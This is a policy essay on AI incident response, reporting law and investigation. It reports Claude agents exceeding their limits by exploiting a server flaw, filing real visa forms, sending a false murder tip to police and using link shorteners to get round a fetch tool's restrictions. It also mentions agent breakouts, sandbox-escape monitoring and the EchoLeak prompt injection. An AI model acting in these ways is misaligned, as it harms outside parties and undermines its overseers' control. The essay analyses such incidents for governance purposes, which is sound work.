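Whether a company can respond to a bad update by going back to an earlier version of the model depends on who holds its weights.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can run complete copies on their own computers without any connection to the developer. If the model later turns out to be dangerous, the developer can take down the original file, publish a corrected version and warn the users it knows about, but it can't delete the copies other people hold. Some users will have altered the model and passed it on under another name. A car maker can use registration records to write to owners during a recall, but nobody keeps such a register for downloaded weights. The same limits apply to stolen weights. Developers therefore have most of their opportunity to contain a model before they release it.

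The ambulance service's tool, by contrast, probably sends each call over the internet to a model on the developer's servers, so the developer decides which versions are available. Developers retire old versions, partly because keeping them running ties up computing capacity. The vendor may also have rebuilt its product around the new model, so that the old one no longer works properly with it. The service can ask the vendor to restore the old version, and the vendor can ask the developer, but the service by itself can only restrict the tool or switch it off. A contract can require notice of updates, or fix the model version for a set period, if the buyer asks for these terms.

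A deployer that runs published weights on its own servers doesn't have this difficulty. The developer can't recall the weights, so the deployer can keep the old version for as long as it likes and easily go back to it. However, the deployer must find and install any safety fixes itself.

Dependence on a supplier can hamper the response in other ways. In its readiness checklist, SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, asks what a company would do if its model provider refused to process the company's files during an incident, and whether it could switch to computing capacity it controls without going through a purchasing process. An ambulance service that cannot make that switch needs a fallback that doesn't use AI.

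### Anthropic's unintended model actions

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published by Anthropic on 9 October 2026, describes unintended actions its Claude models took during tests and internal use. It groups them into four kinds: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, working around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get past limits on a tool that fetches web pages. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request, and said it had notified each agency and briefed the White House.

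One of the websites involved was the State Department's, where agents filed 20 nonimmigrant visa applications, one in May and 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). Cross (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* that the applications were incomplete and that the agents filed them after practice environments had failed to load. The department had not processed any of them when Anthropic's reviewers discovered the activity.

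In the other prominent case, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a form on the Philadelphia police's website late on 18 July. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes the message, which began "I may have information regarding this case" and described seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. Anthropic found the submission on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, two days before it published its report.

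The police called the "two-month delay" in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable" and said the company must strengthen its safeguards. By the dates the police gave, the delay was 81 days. Anthropic took 72 of those days to find the tip and nine to report it, so faster reporting alone could have shortened the delay by nine days at most. Anthropic attributes the tip to the model generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The model's instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

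That explanation is plausible. It also shows that a list of forbidden actions gives little protection when an agent can reach any page on the internet, since whoever wrote this list presumably didn't anticipate a murder inquiry. The federal definition of a control incident covers breaches of implicit as well as explicit policies, so the event could still qualify despite the gap in the instructions, though people could disagree about whether one false tip is "significant".

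Anthropic said the cases it had identified had minimal impact and considered them much less severe than the intrusions it had disclosed in July and September. The known facts support this, but the company's response had little to do with the outcome in Philadelphia. The tip did no damage there because the police department's system marked it as spam, for reasons officials did not explain, and it never reached a detective. Anthropic might also have prevented the 19 visa applications filed in August if someone there had noticed the single one filed in May and treated it as a warning.

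Anthropic then chose one of the narrower containment options. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company cut live web access for internal evaluations. EconoTimes says Anthropic narrowed access by switching off some live web capabilities, and added more oversight. This let testing continue but probably made it less realistic, because a model that works only with copies of websites may behave differently on real ones.

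### What to show before a system resumes

Practice 7 asks a company to verify and strengthen containment before its agents start work again. For a system that has hurt people, a convincing case for resuming would include more than that:

- The company can explain the harm that has already happened. The full inquiry into root causes may take months, but staff should at least be able to reproduce the failure and make it stop.
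- The repaired system handles the failed cases correctly and does no worse on others. The ambulance service could run the nine days of calls through the tool again, along with a sample of strokes and sick children.
- The monitoring would catch a repeat. Staff can test this by feeding in rankings they know to be wrong and checking that an alert reaches a person.
- Staff can stop the system again quickly, and the fallback works.
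- A named executive has seen this evidence, including the risks that remain, and has agreed to restart.

A company that resumes testing before it can explain what its agents have been doing risks harm. OpenAI did this shortly before the Hugging Face breach. Its repairs may have been adequate for the outage that prompted them, but they did not prevent the intrusion.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes measures at Anthropic that would support such a case. The company built a classifier that checks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment, and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Anthropic also ran automated monitors over records of recent evaluations of unreleased models. In the evaluations that used its own sandbox tooling, it found that no model had broken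 through the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find configuration errors that models had used, but none led to a compromise of outside systems.

These checks are useful for the failures they target, but they might well have missed the false tip, because Haiku 4.5 was a released model that already had permission to use the web and had not escaped from anything. A company that resumes after one kind of incident should therefore also look for harm its agents could do within their permissions.

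### Whether the practices serve outside victims

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the federal practices leave victims dangerously exposed. The document's structure supports this objection, since most of the ten practices concern what a developer does inside its own systems. Outsiders appear mainly in practice 8, on coordination with affected parties, and in the recommendation for a channel through which they can submit reports.

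Such a channel helps only a victim who knows which company to contact. The Philadelphia police had a message purportedly from a witness, and nothing in its quoted text pointed to Anthropic or to any AI. Hugging Face detected and contained its intruders without knowing whose they were. A company can use the SANS checklist to check whether its response plan covers a breach caused by a vendor's internal test, including whom to call, what to request and what it owes its own customers.

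Even a victim who knows whom to ask may get little information. Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, asked Anthropic for logs of the incidents it had disclosed in July. In September he wrote that the company had not released them or fully answered most of his questions. This is only one side of the dispute, and a company can have good reason to withhold security details in logs. Still, an ambulance service or a bereaved family would have much less leverage than a congressman.

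The agencies reasonably emphasise developers. Only the organisation running an agent can stop it at the source, and it usually has the best record of what the agent did, so a well-prepared developer protects people who will never hear of the practices. Voluntary guidance also can't give victims any rights. But within those limits, the agencies could have done more. For example, they could have listed what a notice to an affected party should contain: what the agent did and when, which accounts or records it touched, what the developer has saved, and whom to call.

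## Who must be told, and how soon

The federal practices are voluntary, but several laws require a company to report a serious AI incident. Most of these reports must go to a government office, not to the people harmed. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, lists what the designers of any reporting system must decide: what the system is for, who files and receives reports, which incidents count, whether harm must already have happened, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters can stay anonymous, and what happens once a report arrives. The AI laws differ on these points.

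### The three clocks

Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, uses the false tip to the Philadelphia police to distinguish three points at which a clock can start: when the harm happens, when the company becomes aware of it, and when the company reports it. In Philadelphia, far more time passed between the tip and the company's discovery of it than between the discovery and the report.

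Legal deadlines for reporting AI incidents generally run from when a company becomes aware of the incident, so a company with poor monitoring can take months to notice one and still report it on time. Noticing an incident often takes longer than reporting it afterwards. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) describes a series of agent breakouts that AI firms disclosed weeks or months after the event, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. Cutting a deadline from 15 days to three would have made little difference to most of those delays, and requiring companies to look for incidents would have done more to shorten them.

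It is also hard to say when awareness began. In the dispatch case, it could be when one dispatcher senses that something is wrong with the queue, when a supervisor compares three calls, or when an engineer proves that the update changed the rankings. These moments may be weeks apart, and a company that wants more time has a reason to prefer the last, so a well-drafted law makes suspicion enough to start the reporting period.

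### High-risk systems in the EU

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, which in the dispatch case is the vendor, to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices product safety, in the country where the incident occurred. The provider must report immediately after it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident.

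Some incidents have shorter limits. If someone has died, the provider must report as soon as it suspects that the system was a cause, and no later than 10 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure or involves a widespread infringement, which roughly means a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states.

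Few companies can explain a failure within two days, or even 10. The Frontier Model Forum warned governments in May 2026 against timelines too short for thorough analysis. Article 73 largely addresses this concern by letting a provider file an incomplete first report and complete it later. Short deadlines would become a problem again if authorities treated honest mistakes in a first report as evidence of bad faith.

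After filing its report, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. If the investigation would alter the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes, the provider must tell the authorities first. The authority has seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures, and it must immediately notify the European Commission. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, the authority must also inform the public bodies that protect those rights. The public has no general right to read the report, and the Act's confidentiality rules protect trade secrets in it. Article 73 does not require the provider to tell the victims.

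When a deployer identifies a serious incident, its main duty, under Article 26, is to immediately inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it can't reach the provider, it takes on the reporting duty itself.

Article 73 also avoids some double reporting. Providers of standalone high-risk systems who already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU law report only rights infringements under the AI Act. The same applies to providers of AI in medical devices. If regulators classed the dispatch tool as a medical device, the vendor would report the deaths under the medical device rules, which also set limits of two, 10 and 15 days.

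It is less clear when these rules start to apply. The Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744), the set of amendments that postponed the high-risk requirements, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems, which include emergency dispatch, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An online copy of Article 73 still shows the original date for standalone systems, 2 August 2026.

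The duty to report under Article 73 probably has no practical effect for the dispatch tool until December 2027. Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, and *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, describes the postponed provisions as those that define the legal framework for such systems. Until that framework applies, an authority would struggle to show that a vendor had a high-risk system to report on. A lawyer could argue that the duty began in August 2026 as planned, because Article 73 is in a different chapter of the Act from the high-risk requirements, but this argument seems weak in practice.

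Even then, the duty may not apply to every tool. The Act's grace period exempts systems already on the market until their design changes significantly. The vendor of such a system could argue that the duty does not apply because the update that contributed to three deaths was not a significant change.

The Commission's guidance on Article 73 is also late. The Act set a deadline of 2 August 2025, but the Commission did not publish even a draft until 26 September, and it invited comments until 7 November (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Before the Omnibus, the law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from August 2026 (*European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*). The Commission does not appear to have published a final version by early December 2026, so companies are still working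 from the draft.

### General-purpose models in the EU

The developer of the underlying model is subject to different rules, which the Omnibus did not postpone. Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, these providers must track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". The reports go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

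The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets specific deadlines for reporting without "undue delay". A developer that has signed its safety and security chapter has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach (including theft of the model's weights), 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Each period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. The developer then sends an intermediate report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

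The first report includes the dates of the incident, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved and the developer's response. The root cause analysis can wait for later reports. The Commission has since published a template for these reports, and act legal notes that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

The Code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025. A developer that does not sign is still bound by Article 55, but it can argue about what "undue delay" means. The Code's deadlines are also more useful than Article 73's, because the follow-up reports oblige a company to keep explaining itself after public attention has moved on. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, identifies a gap later in the process, where EU rules require neither an independent external investigation nor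 routine sharing of the lessons with other developers.

### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 requires frontier model developers to report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

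The standard report is short and gives the date of the incident, the reasons it meets the legal definition, a plain statement of what happened, and whether the model was in internal use. California's public records law does not apply to these reports, so journalists and victims cannot request them. The office may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. From 2027, it must produce an annual summary of anonymised, combined information.

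New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). According to Governor Kathy Hochul's announcement of the law, the 72 hours start when a developer determines that an incident has occurred. If so, the New York and Californian deadlines may differ less than they appear to, because a developer could spend two weeks deciding whether an event qualifies and then file within three days.

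Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028, it requires large developers to undergo an annual independent audit, the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor who reads internal records could find incidents that a developer never reported.

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | What starts the clock | Outer limit |
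|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system, to the national market surveillance authority | Awareness of the incident | 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement; 10 for a death; 15 otherwise |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatory with a systemic-risk model, to the AI Office | Awareness that the model was involved | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
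| California, SB 53 | Frontier developer, to the Office of Emergency Services | Discovery of the incident | 15 days; 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developer, to the state's new AI office | Determination that an incident occurred | 72 hours |

### The dispatch case, day by day

Suppose the dispatch case happens in an EU country in 2028, when the high-risk rules apply, and the tool is not a medical device and is too new for the grace period. Suppose also that the developer's model carries systemic risk and that the developer has signed the Code.

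- Day 1: The developer's update goes live.
- Day 2: The first patient dies. Nobody suspects the ranking, so no deadline is running.
- Day 9: The third patient dies. A supervisor compares the calls, suspects the ranking and switches it off. The ambulance service must now inform the vendor immediately, and then the authority.
- Day 11: The service's message, sent to a general support address over a weekend, reaches someone at the vendor who understands it. The vendor has until day 21 at the latest, but because someone has died and it suspects its own tool, it should report at once.
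- Day 12: The vendor files an incomplete first report. The authority notifies the Commission and has until day 19 to take appropriate measures.
- Day 14: The vendor traces the change to the new model and tells the developer, which has until day 24 to file its first report with the AI Office.
- Day 24: The developer files on its last permitted day. If the incident is still unresolved, an intermediate report is due by day 52.

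Everyone in this version meets the deadlines, but the AI Office doesn't hear from the developer until 22 days after the first death. The national authority passed the vendor's report to the Commission on day 12, so the AI Office could hear earlier that way, but the report may not have named the model. If 20 ambulance services use the same tool, the other 19 need a warning on day 9 rather than day 24, and Article 73 doesn't provide for one. The Act's separate rules on corrective action require a provider to inform deployers when it recalls, disables or corrects a non-compliant system, so the warning depends on how quickly the vendor accepts that its tool is at fault.

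The vendor's deadline is open to dispute because Article 73 counts from the day when "the provider or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware. If the vendor's reporting period starts with the ambulance service's suspicion on day 9, the deadline is day 19 rather than day 21. The phrase more plausibly covers cases in which the deployer must report in the provider's place, but a careful vendor would use the earlier date and give its customers an emergency number.

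The ban on altering the system gives the vendor another reason to file early. Switching the ranking off changes nothing an investigator needs, but testing repairs on the live tool might. The vendor therefore can't test repairs that way as part of its investigation until it has informed the authority. A one-page report on day 12 meets that requirement.

Whether and when the developer must report depends heavily on facts outside its control. Its reporting period starts only when somebody tells it that its model was involved, so if the vendor waited until day 40 to tell it, the developer could lawfully report on day 50. If its model fell below the systemic-risk threshold, it would have no duty to report under Article 55.

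If the same deaths occurred in December 2026, the high-risk rules would not yet apply. The vendor would probably have no duty to report under the AI Act, but the developer would have one, even though it has never dealt with a patient. The AI Office would then learn of the deaths only if the vendor chose to tell the developer.

The AI Act's reporting timetable does not include the families, so the whole procedure can finish without anyone contacting them. They may learn what happened from the ambulance service, through national rules on medical errors, or from a journalist.

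### The US federal process

The US has no general federal duty to report, but Merken and Scarcella list narrower duties that may apply. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and all 50 states require notice to people whose personal data a breach has exposed. Because these rules protect investors and the owners of data, a tool that sends ambulances in the wrong order could cause deaths without triggering either duty.

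Members of Congress have proposed broader duties. Warner (2026) introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, a Senate bill to improve the tracking and processing of AI security and safety incidents. Merken and Scarcella describe another bill that would require companies to report attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill".

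The White House has moved faster, though without new legal powers. Hoefer reports that in October 2026, after Anthropic's disclosures, the White House's task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to disclose any incident involving their models immediately and to repair the damage without delay. At its first formal meeting on 15 October, the task force put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, in charge of designing a process for companies to flag incidents to federal officials. Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force has 120 days for its work, which would end in mid-February 2027. It also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, and one of the report's three subjects is model control and accountability.

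The next day, NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary practices that add channels for sharing information with the three agencies about control incidents and near misses. Hoefer points out that the task force covers incidents involving advanced models broadly, including hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards), while the agencies' document covers AI agents that cross a control boundary on their own.

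Developers still lack a complete procedure to follow, because "immediately" has not been defined and the single point of contact is still being designed. Reuters describes the task force as a group of advisers, so its demand for disclosure does not by itself create a legal duty, and a company that waited three weeks to report would not be breaking the law by ignoring it. Companies still have strong reasons to comply, since the same administration buys their products and can make trouble for them.

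At a task force meeting on November 12, Michael described progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents, according to an administration statement quoted by Reuters. Members also discussed how to encourage critical infrastructure providers to disclose weaknesses and attacks without fear of legal consequences.

Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push, Tariff Extensions* (2026) summarises an account by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. According to that account, the task force urged federal agencies to give at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that voluntarily report cybersecurity vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith. It also asked for clearer reporting requirements with less duplication. The stated aim was to limit the regulatory liability of companies affected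 by AI-driven cyberattacks.

Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post on a software company's website, presents this as relief for AI companies. Neither Reuters nor the think tank's account supports that reading. In the Hugging Face breach, the relief would most naturally have gone to the victim, Hugging Face, not to OpenAI. The wording about good-faith reports is loose, so a developer might try to claim the relief, but agencies would have to agree. The recommendation concerns action by regulators, so people harmed by a company that qualified could still sue it.

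### Whether the law should protect a candid report

A safe harbour is a legal promise that a candid report will not be used, or not fully used, against the organisation that made it. The case for one starts with the details in a useful report, which Hoefer says may include exactly what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew at the time and which safeguards fell short. Other companies need those details to prevent the next incident, but a plaintiff's lawyer or a prosecutor would also want them to establish what the company knew and when.

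A sensible lawyer will advise a client to report only the legal minimum. According to an essay from the AI Incident Database, product liability for software could also make companies more reluctant to collect incident records in the first place, and many already gather user complaints, bug reports and flagged flaws without calling them incidents. Records under those names are harder for an investigator to find and compare.

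Existing AI rules do little to stop incident reports from being used against those who file them. The EU's assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing is useful, but it doesn't stop anyone from using the facts in the report. California keeps reports from the public, but that doesn't keep them out of enforcement cases. GovAI therefore recommends piloting safe harbours to encourage candid, early reporting.

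Victims have good reason to object. *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), contrasts ordinary liability, which deters harm and compensates victims, with immunity that companies earn through openness and outside audits. If the families in the dispatch case can't use the vendor's report, they lose evidence while everyone else benefits from the vendor's candour. The vendor might also put its most damaging discoveries into the protected report to keep them out of court. And it seems strange to reward a company for filing a report that the law already requires.

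A partial answer is a safe harbour that protects the report but not the facts in it. American patient safety law takes a similar approach. Hospitals can analyse their errors in confidential reports that courts mostly can't obtain, but the patient's lawyers can still get the medical record. In the dispatch case, the vendor's written analysis would be privileged, but the families could still demand the call rankings, the test results and the emails from before the deaths. This would keep the vendor from hiding old evidence in a new report. It would help families less if they didn't know which records to ask for, because they couldn't see the analysis that would have told them.

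Aviation rules suggest a better boundary for protecting people who report problems. American pilots can report safety problems to a system run by NASA, which does not regulate them and removes identifying details. Their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, will generally waive the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot filed a report within 10 days. The waiver does not cover accidents or crimes, so it applies mostly when nobody has been hurt and there is no victim whose claim it could weaken.

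An AI safe harbour could follow the same line. Suppose a dispatcher at another ambulance service notices on day 3 that the tool has ranked a cardiac call too low, and corrects it in time. A protected report of that near miss could have saved two lives without depriving anyone of a legal claim. After a death, the case for protection is much weaker, because the law can require the report and the families need the information in it. If a legislature did protect reports of deaths, it should at least require the company to tell the families that an AI system was involved and which records exist.

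Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that voluntary reports from AI companies "have proven insufficient" and calls for mandatory reporting with powers to investigate. This is compatible with safe harbours. GovAI's brief combines them with compulsory reporting of near misses, independent investigation of the serious ones and rules on which data developers must preserve. While a legal duty gets reports filed, safe harbours may make them more honest. It is unclear how much more honest they would make reports from AI companies, which have far larger commercial stakes than an aircraft pilot, so it makes sense to begin with a trial scheme that expires unless it produces better reports.

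## How the causes are investigated

A company's first report to a regulator usually contains its best guess about the cause, which someone then has to check. In the dispatch case, that means finding out why the tool ranked the cardiac calls too low, whether the patients would have survived if the tool had ranked the calls correctly, and why nobody caught the fault for nine days. Each answer depends on different records, some of which may not exist.

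### What an investigator needs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides possible causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. System factors come from development and include the training data, the developer's standing instructions to the model (the system prompt) and the code that passes information in and out. Contextual factors arise during a particular use, such as an ambiguous request, a broken tool or a web page with hidden commands. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in how the system handles its inputs, such as overlooking one or misjudging its importance. The term doesn't imply a human-like mind.

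The right repair depends on the cause. If a transcription service dropped the words "chest pain" before the call reached the dispatch tool, retraining the dispatch tool's model would not fix the problem. Investigators need several kinds of records to tell these causes apart.

| Record | What it helps establish | Why it may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Whether the updated model handled a given call | The vendor logged only the product's name, which did not change |
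| Prompts and outputs | What the tool received about the caller and where it placed the call | The storage period has ended, or a contract forbids storage |
| Tool calls | What the system looked up or did in other software | The log shows the request but not the state of the other software |
| Configuration | Whether settings, the system prompt or the surrounding code changed | A repair overwrote it, or the vendor treats it as a trade secret |
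| Human overrides | How often dispatchers disagreed with the ranking | Staff moved calls by hand without recording it |
| Operator's identity | Whose agent took an action | The agent used a public form or stolen credentials |

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, tells organisations to keep at least the prompts, outputs, tool calls, and any queries sent to systems that retrieve documents for the model.

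Routine deletion is the simplest reason for a gap. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered to store nothing for approved customers unless the law required it. Thirty days would be enough in the dispatch case, where staff noticed the problem on day 9, but too short for an error like the false tip in Philadelphia, which Anthropic took 72 days to find.

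Companies have a good reason to delete logs, since an emergency call may contain a name, an address and a medical history. Removing names doesn't fully eliminate the privacy risk. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from data that had supposedly been made safe. Ezell and colleagues suggest storing complete logs for a default period, extending it if an investigation needs more time, and setting longer periods for uses where incidents are more likely or more severe. Emergency dispatch is one of those uses, so someone would have to protect months of emergency call records.

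Even logs that survive can be of little use. Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* reports a warning from the US cybersecurity agency that logs may not help investigators if they arrive late, lack key details or have unreliable timestamps. If the vendor's clock runs three minutes ahead of the ambulance service's clock, the records could show a crew leaving before the tool ranked the call.

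Investigators can easily overlook overrides because they happen outside the AI system. The night dispatcher's decision to move a man with chest pain up the queue is the best early evidence of the fault, but only if the software recorded it. Without that record, the tool appears to have ranked the call correctly.

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. This text can reveal a false assumption, but Ezell and colleagues caution that it doesn't always reflect how the model reached its output. Investigators should therefore treat it as a lead to test.

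### Tying an agent's action to its operator

The ambulance service knows whose tool it bought, but Hugging Face and the Philadelphia police had to deal with agents whose operator they could not identify.

NIST (2026) describes a project on identifying software and AI agents so that access-control systems can distinguish them from people. In principle, each agent would carry a credential, the websites it visits would record that credential, and its operator would keep a list matching each credential to a task. A victim could then learn within minutes whom to call.

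This works less well for the incidents in which it matters most. An agent that breaks into a system may use someone else's credentials, and a public tip form requires none. Investigators therefore have to rely on the operator's own records. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend routing an agent's necessary network access through a monitored gateway, which could let a developer search the agent's traffic for a victim's web address. The agencies also recommend single-use infrastructure, meaning computing environments discarded after one task. Discarding an environment limits what an agent can leave behind, but it can also destroy evidence unless the organisation first saves the logs elsewhere.

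Groups of agents are harder to trace. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a Washington think tank, told the US government that it is immensely difficult to establish what deployed agents are doing, whom they interact with and where each piece of their software comes from. Sidhu and colleagues write that agents' memory systems may not support an investigation. When one agent passes a task to another, the second agent's log may contain only the instruction, not the human request behind it.

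### What the AI Act's logging duties secure

From December 2027, the EU will require standalone high-risk systems, such as the dispatch tool, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (*Article 12*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). The records must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use.

The EU AI Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition in public places. Their logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match and who verified the result. The Act gives no such list for a dispatch tool, so a vendor could argue that a timestamp and a final ranking are enough. Technical standards may eventually settle this, but most don't exist yet. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025),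 updated in October 2026, only one harmonised standard for the Act had appeared by then, and it concerned quality management.

Providers and deployers must each keep the logs for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* and the European Commission's *Article 26*, two online copies of the provisions. Data protection law can change that period, and both duties cover only logs the organisation controls. If the prompts and outputs are stored on the developer's servers, it's possible that neither the vendor nor the ambulance service controls them. These two duties don't apply to the developer, because it supplies a general-purpose model, not the high-risk system. The vendor can solve this problem by keeping its own copy of the prompts and outputs or requiring the developer to keep one.

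Records kept for only six months may also be gone before a lawsuit begins. Families often take longer than that to find a lawyer, and they may not yet know that software ranked the call. Once a provider has reported a serious incident, the Act bans it from altering the system before informing the authorities, but this does not protect records that have already expired.

### Finding a cause when outputs vary

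Investigators can replay a call through the tool, but a single replay proves little. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so the tool may rank the same call third in one run and ninth in the next. Investigators need to replay the call many times and compare the results to see how often the tool gets it wrong.

Suppose investigators run one of the fatal calls 200 times through each version of the model. The old version ranks it too low in 4 runs (2%) and the new version in 90 (45%). So at least 43 of every 45 errors under the new version, or about 96%, would not have happened under the old one. This is strong evidence that the update caused the low ranking, but it doesn't show that the ranking caused the death.

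The replay also has to recreate the original conditions. Ezell and colleagues say an investigator needs the model version, settings and inputs, among other things, and severe incidents may justify access to the surrounding code or the model's internals. In their example, a customer service agent normally looks up a customer's orders but gives generic advice when the order system limits the number of requests. An investigator who replayed the conversation at a quiet hour would see nothing wrong. A similar problem arises with the dispatch tool, because a call's rank depends on the other calls waiting at that moment, so investigators need the whole queue.

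Comparing versions is harder when several things changed at once. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and the company could not immediately say why. According to Ezell and colleagues, it suspected that changes that had each looked beneficial might have caused the problem in combination. Four changes produce 16 possible combinations, and the developer can test them only if it logged the changes and can still build each version. The cause may also lie outside the model. A month later, xAI's Grok chatbot began raising claims of white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations after someone modified its system prompt. Investigators who tested the model without that prompt could have missed the cause.

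Investigators next ask what would have happened without the system. In the dispatch case, they would estimate where the call should have ranked, how much sooner a crew could have reached the patient, and how much the delay reduced the chance of survival. Each estimate adds uncertainty. If an earlier crew would have raised the patient's chance of survival from 25% to 40%, the delay did serious harm, but nobody can say that the patient would have lived. Some laws address such gaps in proof with presumptions of causation.

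The answer also depends on what the new model is compared with. The old model might have ranked a call correctly, while a tired dispatcher without the tool would have ranked it as low as the new model did. The old model is the right comparison for judging the update, but the comparison with human dispatchers matters more when judging whether the service should use the tool at all.

Death counts alone won't establish the cause. If the service normally loses two such patients in nine days, it would lose three or more about a third of the time by chance. Replaying stored calls is therefore very valuable, and a service that stored none may never be able to prove what happened.

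Aviation investigators use the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which Ezell and colleagues take as a model. It sorts causes into four levels: unsafe acts, the conditions that made them likely, supervision, and the organisation as a whole. For example, a dispatcher may have sent crews to patients in the wrong order after a faulty software update. The shift may have been understaffed, the supervisor may have discouraged overrides, and the vendor may not have tested emergency calls after the update. An inquiry that examined only the dispatcher's actions would leave the other causes in place.

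Reporting forms can encourage investigators to stop too early. Sidhu and colleagues compare the European Commission's form with an OECD framework. The Commission's form has a broad question about what went wrong and leaves the root cause for the final report, while the OECD framework offers categories such as human error and overreliance from the start. The categories make incidents easier to compare, but a company under pressure may choose "human error" on the first day and then find reasons to keep it. One taxonomy reduces this risk by labelling each cause "known" or "potential".

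### Three kinds of inquiry

The company's own inquiry is usually the fastest, because its engineers already have the logs and understand the system. Any competent developer should have a procedure for such an inquiry. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group, published OpenAI's description of its formal plans, which include response leads, on-call staff and lessons from earlier incidents. The institute found no information on a framework at Google DeepMind for reporting serious incidents.

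Outsiders can seldom check a company's own investigation. In 2025, researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, called EchoLeak, but Ezell and colleagues point out that the public notices left out the information needed to tell why the assistant complied or whether the fix was adequate. Some of that secrecy was sensible, but companies also have little reason to publish a finding that their managers ignored a warning.

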